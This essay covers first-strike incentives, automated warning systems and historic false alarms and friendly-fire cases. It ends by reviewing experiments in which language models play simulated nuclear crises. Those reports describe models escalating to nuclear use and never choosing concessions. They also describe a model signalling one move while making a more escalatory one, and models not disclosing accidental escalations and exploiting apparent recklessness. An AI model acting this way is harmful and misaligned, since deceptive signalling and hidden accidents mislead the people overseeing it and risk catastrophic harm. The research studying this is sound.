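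Fearon then gives the condition for peace between two states. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if B does, and the war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A will keep the peace if its share is at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, what it could expect from attacking. B will keep the peace if A's share is at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No share satisfies both when

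*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance when B does, and war would cost each side 15 per cent of the territory's value, any share for A between 45 and 55 per cent keeps the peace. If A's chances are instead 70 and 30 per cent, A needs at least 55 per cent of the territory to stay peaceful, but B will stay peaceful only if A gets at most 45 per cent, so at least one of them will want to attack however they divide it.

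The result holds only for weapons that improve the odds of winning for whoever attacks first. Fearon finds that weapons that only reduce the attacker's losses narrow the range of possible deals without creating this problem, and that weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can make war less attractive. So evidence that drones or targeting software favour the attacker in general doesn't show that the result applies to them.

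He also doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages probably leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems, such as misjudging how far a rival will go, more likely to end in war.

Fearon is even more sceptical about the burglar's problem, in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to. He says two governments should be able to resolve this by talking, and cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries don't fall into Schelling's spiral. Powell's argument agrees with Schelling's own result for calm players who know the risks. It is less reassuring when people are frightened or warning systems are faulty, the two cases in which Schelling did find a spiral.

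Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism causes pre-emptive attacks and preventive wars. In a preventive war, the declining state attacks because its rising rival can't commit to not exploiting its strength later. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common than pre-emptive ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether a state might start a preventive war to stop a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI. It gives reasons for doubt, including that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, but doesn't rule it out. It also warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

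### Machine speed

Software could affect decisions about striking first by shortening the time leaders have to make them. Armed forces want to fight at what a former US deputy defence secretary called "machine speed", acting before the enemy can respond. Horowitz describes how a nuclear-armed government might then fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack and before anything has landed, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. Launch on warning is dangerous because it depends on the kind of alarm that may have a 1 per cent chance of being real. People in a hurry also rely on intuition, which makes them less likely to treat a reported attack as a malfunction, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

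In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, the strategist James Johnson (2023) argues that even tools that seem to give commanders more time leave them with less, because the tools speed up the war as a whole. In a crisis, a government has to signal both that it will fight if it must and that it is holding fire for now. These signals are subtle, and Johnson expects people working at machine speed to miss them.

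Johnson also considers handing retaliation to a machine. An enemy couldn't hope that fear would prevent retaliation, so the threat might deter better than one that depended on a person. But once the machine was running, nobody could stop it, and a false signal or a hacked sensor could start a nuclear war. Johnson acknowledges that there is little evidence on nuclear escalation and that his arguments are mostly deductive.

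Horowitz also gives the opposing argument, that leaders have longer to think if software recognises a launch sooner. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 of them to assess the warning, leaders have eight minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to three minutes, they have 17. If faster weapons then cut the flight time to eight minutes, they have five, which is less than they had before either change. Whether leaders gain or lose time depends on whether assessment time or flight time falls by more.

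Horowitz adds that armed forces have their own reasons to be careful, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. In *Risky Business*, a seminar summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, he notes that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. He thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

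### Forces that survive a first strike

To reduce the fear of surprise attack, Schelling proposed protecting the weapons each side would use to retaliate. If the enemy can hit back even after being struck first, striking first saves very little, and *a* rises towards *b*. With *b* = 100 and *a* = 95, leaders would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. They could also wait to find out whether an alarm was real, since they could still retaliate after an attack.

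This reasoning led him to some odd conclusions. A missile that can hit only cities gives its owner no reason to strike first, but one accurate enough to destroy other missiles does. He thought the United States should hope that nobody could find a reliable way to detect submarines, even while its own navy searched for one, and that it shouldn't want to be the only country whose submarines were safe from attack.

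More missiles could also be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400.

AI could weaken this protection if drones, sensors and software made it possible to track mobile launchers and submarines continuously. Horowitz thinks this is harder than it sounds. The attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, while the enemy was trying to hide them. At sea, the attacker would need enormous numbers of sensors, along with advances in batteries and other technology. But a country can become dangerous merely because it thinks it might lose its deterrent.

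Horowitz argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, while those that feel vulnerable are more tempted to automate. He suggests North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. The countries least protected against a first strike may therefore be the most willing to rely on automated warning.

### Does the cost of war prevent a first strike?

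It is tempting to reply that nuclear war would be so terrible that nobody would start one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that partly supports this. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* the cost of the war if it doesn't, and *I* a cost the attacker pays either way. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

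(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *D* = 100 and we ignore *I*, the prize must be worth more than 900 when π is 0.1, more than 100 when it is 0.5, and more than about 11 when it is 0.9. A more destructive war raises this threshold, and so does a more secure enemy arsenal. But π is also a belief. If a leader believes, based on software, that nine-tenths of the enemy's launchers have been found when only half have, the leader may think the threshold is much lower than it is.

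The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which frightened leaders doubt. In the threshold model, making the war ten times worse for both the side that strikes first and the side that is struck raises *a* from 20 to 200 and *b* from 100 to 1,000, so the threshold stays at 0.2. The horror of nuclear war is therefore a strong reason not to attack for gain, but it discourages a pre-emptive strike only to the extent that the attacker would still suffer it after striking first.

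### Better information, and the people who set the numbers

AI might also make warnings more accurate. If it cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, a million watches would produce 99 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance of attack after an alarm would rise to about 50 per cent, so leaders with a threshold of 0.2 would strike at a single alarm and be wrong about half the time. They would make fewer mistakes than if they had struck at every alarm from the old system, but more than if they had followed the model and ignored the old system's single alarms.

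Schelling knew that better warning technology doesn't always make things safer, because its owners may change their settings in a way that produces more false alarms. He still thought it could be worth paying to improve an enemy's warning system, since an enemy that can see no attack is coming has less reason to launch one. Horowitz adds that distrust is also dangerous, because officers who have lost faith in a good system may ignore it when it correctly shows that an alarm was false.

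All these results depend on the values of *a* and *b* that people supply. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives language models a crisis scenario stating that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces annihilation, which puts both *a* and the threshold near zero. The simple model also counts only one's own losses. If designers add a penalty *E* for attacking an enemy that wasn't going to attack, the threshold becomes (*a* + *E*) / (*b* + *E*). With *a* = 20, *b* = 100 and *E* = 80, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.56.

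As with the second look at a suspected launcher, a program can recommend dispersing aircraft or telephoning the rival government only if someone has given it that option. People can add such options and change the penalties, so the program won't necessarily recommend a first strike. But leaders who are convinced that only the first to strike will survive will build that belief into the program, and an officer who sees only its recommendation won't know that their belief determined it.

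## Case reports: false alarms and wrongful attacks by automated systems

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, began building a computer model to warn its leaders when the United States might be tempted to strike first. The fullest public account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an originally top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that collects declassified records, spent 12 years getting it released.

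### How the KGB scored the danger of attack

The KGB called the programme RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model used more than 40,000 weighted data items, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped*. The data reportedly covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

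The model scored Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the source, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the claim is. Such an attack would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a score below 40 is not evidence that an enemy is about to launch.

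The score measured Soviet strength relative to America's. The KGB's analysts treated a low score as a warning of war because they assumed that the United States might attack if it had decisive superiority. The United States was not planning a first strike, so the score could have been roughly right about the balance of power and still have been a bad warning. Because American power was fixed at 100, the Soviet score could also fall without any hostile act, for example if the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one.

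Alongside the model, KGB officers abroad collected signs of war preparations. From February 1983, Moscow required those in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The political officers working on this in London didn't believe an attack was close, but they sent what Moscow asked for. Blood drives were on the list of warning signs, so one report described a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Another, about a cruise missile exercise, came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. Officers had written many of the reports in response to Moscow's own questions, so these weren't the independent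 confirmation they appeared to be.

### Did the model influence Soviet leaders?

American intelligence agencies concluded in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their statements to the contrary as propaganda. After more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, the Board concluded that key Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack. It relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain.

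The Board was much less sure about the computer model's influence. It called Soviet leaders highly dependent on the model, and suggested that a numerical score might have appealed to them because nearly all had trained as engineers. But it wrote that how far the model drove the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". It found no evidence that the leaders had made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans.

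The strongest evidence of fear comes from November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet fighter-bombers armed with nuclear bombs stood ready around the clock in East Germany during the exercise. The American officers running the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and did not respond. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the signs might mean. In Schelling's terms, one side's low response kept the spiral from growing.

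Some historians remain unconvinced. The National Security Archive quotes critics who call the study of the war scare an "echo chamber" that relies too much on "the same scanty evidence". There is considerably better evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid than that the model caused their fear. Even if the fear was real, an aircraft alert doesn't show that the model caused it. Soviet doctrine already expected NATO to use an exercise as cover for an attack, so commanders had a reason to raise the alert without consulting the model's score.

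The Board mainly criticized the American estimates for committing to a single conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out several explanations and estimate how likely each was and how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting it. The possibility that the Soviets were genuinely afraid should have affected how the United States ran its exercises, even though propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation in 1984. Ignoring a real fear would have been much more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear.

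### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the American warning system's failures for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The system used satellites to detect the heat of missile launches and radars to track the missiles. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts.

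False indications were common. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, about one every four days, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They called in senior commanders four times, for a threat assessment conference. Nobody ever convened the final stage, a missile attack conference that would include the president.

The first of the four false alarms, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar detected a rocket body about to fall from orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, took a call about it at four in the morning. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

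On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow reached the live displays. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes as misleading the popular account that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

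The third conference followed a real launch of four Soviet missiles in a training exercise. Another computer failure caused the fourth, on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, indicated that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The displays cleared, then indicated that land-based missiles were on their way, and the Pentagon's command post began receiving warnings of its own.

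Within minutes, officers at all the posts decided the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later, the false warning reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the crews started their engines again.

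Investigators traced the June errors to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the warnings they had apparently issued. Engineers added a display and removed the missile numbers from the test messages. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Under a new rule, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data direct from the sensors under most conditions.

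No one died in these incidents, and people disagreed about how dangerous they had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June, saying that trained people had recognised the errors before anyone did anything irreversible. They thought starting the bombers' engines was a sensible way to protect the aircraft. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, points out that the same errors could have had much worse consequences during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Reporters also asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a US defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

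The senators also worried that officers might dismiss a real attack. They had shown that they could dismiss bad data when there was no attack, but a real one might begin while officers were still looking for the source of a false alarm.

Sources disagree on the date of the most famous moment in these alarms. According to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* place it on 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, but the figure of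 2,200 would fit the June alarm, in which a fault turned zeros into 2s.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, about six weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and reported it as a false alarm. He later told interviewers that the system had reported five missiles and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He also distrusted the new equipment, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the heat of missile engines.

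Soviet leaders had little time to correct a mistake. The Board estimated that in most circumstances they would have had no more than ten minutes to agree on a response after confirming an attack. They expected even less once NATO deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany later that year, because they calculated that the missiles would cut warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases, but Soviet planners believed it was 2,500 kilometres.

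Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as is often said, depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real. They could have waited for the radars or rejected the warning themselves. The small number of missiles he relied on was evidence against an attack but could not rule one out, because an enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could order retaliation might have begun with only a few.

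### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that used radar and computers to track aircraft and guide weapons. Its data tapes recorded an airliner climbing steadily on a roughly constant heading and transmitting a civilian identification code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The crew nevertheless concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which hit it about nine miles away.

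Aegis's handling of track numbers contributed to the crew's mistake. Two ships had been tracking the airliner under different numbers, and Aegis merged the tracks under the number used by the frigate USS *Sides*. It then reassigned the airliner's old number, 4474, to an American naval jet elsewhere. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the answer was accurate but described the wrong aircraft. Every reading could be correct and the captain could still receive a false picture, because he and the software were using the same number for different planes.

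The captain of the nearby *Sides*, David Carlson, saw the plane climbing, noticed none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14, and correctly judged that it was a civilian airliner. He didn't tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than he had. His confidence in a system he wasn't using thus kept him from giving a warning that might have prevented the attack.

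Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the defence secretary approved its findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew had misread the Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing, but the Pentagon cleared them and blamed Iran's actions. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the plane had not come to join the battle.

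Crowe's explanation makes attack the default, so a pilot who can't prove his innocence in time will be shot down. This reverses the law of war's presumption of civilian status. The decision was difficult because a captain who waits may lose his ship if the aircraft is a fighter. But the crew could check the plane's altitude without waiting for the pilot to answer the radio.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

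During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. The batteries' computers had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls in Patriot's performance. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were often cut off from other radars and headquarters that could have shown them what was in the sky. Patriot's operating protocol was also "largely automatic", and crews were trained to trust the software.

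Automatic operation makes sense for a heavy missile attack, which may leave no time to consider each target. But in the Iraq war, Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

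Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. Although the rate per sortie might reassure a pilot, an operator deciding whether to let the battery fire should consider the rate per engagement.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its automatic and semi-automatic modes in a CNAS (2017) report. He counts Patriot among the first American weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight, and says the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to get right. An operator watching an automatic system has to recognise the rare cases when it is wrong, and training operators to trust the software makes them less likely to do so.

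The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but its public summary doesn't prove that this would have saved the three men. According to the summary, there was often too little data to identify exact causes, and a working identification system might have prevented both shootdowns even in automatic mode. Slower firing decisions might also have let through one of the nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life.

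### Missing records and missing failures

Only the Patriot case includes a reasonable count of the occasions on which the system could have gone wrong. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only guess that it happened two or three times a year. The public learned of another false alert, which occurred on 28 May 1980, only after officials declassified a memo to Carter. Soviet warning records are much harder to obtain, so the fact that most known false alarms are American doesn't show that American systems were worse.

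Investigators also had a reason to look into these cases, whereas people seldom write long reports about operators who dismissed a bad reading. That makes failures look more common than they were. The record of nuclear alarms is biased in the other direction, because if one had started a nuclear war, there would probably have been no Senate inquiry into it.

None of the known alarms led to war, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if one in four threat assessment conferences ended in a wrongful nuclear launch, there would be a 32 per cent chance of getting through four of them safely. The true risk was probably far lower, since officers had several more steps to go through before anyone could order an attack, but the clean record alone is not enough to show that.

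We also can't easily tell from these cases when people will correct a machine. In June 1980, officers corrected a false warning by comparing it with separate data from the sensors. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread data that were mostly right, and the Patriot crews had learned to trust a classification that was wrong. The officers in 1980 may have done better because they had a better cross-check, or because they were at peace and had no particular reason to expect an attack, while the crews in 1988 and 2003 were in combat and thought they might be the next target. The cases differ in both respects, but experiments on automation bias can vary the quality of the cross-check while keeping the danger the same.

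## Simulation experiments: language models in crises and wars

With language models, researchers can do something close to rerunning the 1980 missile alarm in the middle of a crisis, or putting a different captain on the *Vincennes*. They give a model a written description of a crisis and a list of permitted actions, record its choice, and repeat the exercise with another model, a tighter deadline or a different opponent. In longer experiments, a program works out the consequences of each choice and prompts the model for the next one.

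Armed forces have begun to try language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American military project that uses them to draft operations plans and play through possible courses of action.

### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations of 14 days, with a single model playing all eight imaginary countries in each run. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the design, which they reused in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model summarised the results as the starting point for the next day. Some runs began from a neutral situation, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack, and Rivera's team repeated each set-up ten times.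 The team scored every action, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated early on, and none had calmed the conflict by the end. The escalations were sudden, and the researchers found no pattern in them. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This suggests that RLHF restrains models, but base models also follow instructions less reliably, so some of GPT-4-Base's attacks may have been more random than strategic.

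Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, adding the human comparison that Rivera's experiment lacked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the result cautiously, saying that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* describes it more strongly, calling the models significantly more aggressive and adding that they made little distinction between different kinds of opponent. The simulation had no nuclear options, and developers have since replaced the models used in both Lamparth's and Rivera's experiments.

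### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence*, a paper Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026, describes a much longer experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other in pairs as the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had the better nuclear arsenal and Beta the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

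On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see. A first nuclear threat was 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat against major cities was 850 and all-out war was 1,000.

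The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, not on the number of deaths. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model that launched alone could win.

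| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war by choice | None | 1 game | None |
| All-out nuclear war by accident | None | None | 2 games |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

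News coverage repeated Payne's figure of 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games, which he uses for two different findings. He first writes that both sides made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of games, and later that one or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Both claims are consistent with his other numbers. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a first nuclear threat. The percentages for single models are lower because they count each side separately, and often only one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

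"Use" is slightly too strong, though. Payne counts every move at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950 and moves that the program had raised by accident. He reports only three cases of a threat against cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the figure for whole games is probably close to right. The figures for single models are less certain, especially for Claude, which often stopped at exactly 850.

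Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a side that conceded would normally lose territory, and the scenario texts warned that backing down would bring defections, decline or destruction. Still, returning to the starting positions could also cost territory, and models sometimes did that, so the loss of territory can't be the whole reason.

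Payne also measured deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle levels, where nuclear threats and limited nuclear use begin, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. He interprets this as Claude building trust in order to exploit it. His interpretation is harder to judge because, according to the appendix on how turns worked, each side saw the other's signal only after both had moved. A false signal could therefore damage or build a reputation, but it couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied.

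### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It reached level 450 in one of six games without a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself, and in all eight games with one. The average level of its moves rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

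In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that it would otherwise certainly lose because it had no later turn in which to recover. It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. This was sensible under the game's rules, because Claude had no turn 16 in which to retaliate, but a real government would still have had to face its enemy afterwards.

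The two sets of games also differed in their scenarios. Those without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one included a scenario in which an enemy planned to overthrow the government, with the line "all options must be considered". Another described decisive nuclear action as necessary for success. A model might have been responding to these hints rather than to the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. The minerals game is better evidence for his view because its text didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 also beat Claude in all three of their games with deadlines, after losing all three without.

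The clearest test of the deadline's effect would be to play the same scenario with and without one. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of his First Strike scenario, when he didn't enforce the deadline, but his list of games without a deadline includes no rounds of that scenario.

### Gemini's first strike and GPT-5.2's accidents

The First Strike scenario comes closest to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. According to its text, whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours. When both leaders read this, each is told that the other is about to attack.

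Gemini, playing Alpha against GPT-5.2's Beta, chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4. Its stated reason was that the window for pre-emptive action was closing, because Beta had given its final nuclear warning three turns in a row while steadily increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. This was the only time in the 21 games that a model deliberately chose the highest option. By Gemini's account, nuclear weapons were already in use, so the attack greatly escalated a nuclear war rather than starting one.

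The information about Alpha was also contradictory. Its profile described its nuclear forces as highly survivable, which, on Schelling's reasoning, should have removed most of the advantage of striking first. The scenario's warning of annihilation contradicted that, and Gemini acted on the warning. The text encouraged a first strike but didn't force one. In a First Strike game against Gemini, Claude wrote about a similar conflict. Its profile rated the intelligence about its opponent as only moderately reliable, and it wrote that acting on bad intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to the start line, and later won.

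Random accidents generated by the simulation program caused GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks. Every nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps up the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into all-out war. Some notes in Payne's paper still list the all-out attacks as the model's choices, but his main text corrects this.

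GPT-5.2 twice stopped short of the top of the escalation ladder, which Payne takes as a sign that its training restrained it even under pressure. Two cases are weak evidence for that, and in one of them the model still planned to fire several nuclear weapons. Staying just below the top is also risky. If each final warning had a 10 per cent chance of accidentally leading to an all-out attack, five in a row would have about a 41 per cent chance of leading to at least one.

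Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the side responsible that its move had gone further than intended and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model plainly disclosed an accident to its opponent. Opponents tended to treat the accidents as deliberate, and some models then tried to benefit from looking reckless.

### A benchmark of single decisions

Six months later, Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, reported much lower rates of nuclear use. They used short written scenarios rather than games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that might escalate, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend what a particular country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among taking no forceful action, threatening conventional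 force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

The models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent from GLM-4.7.

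The models' answers depended heavily on the country. Averaged over all the models, answers to otherwise identical situations included a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries, including Pakistan, do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had less effect. It raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and made no significant difference for the other five.

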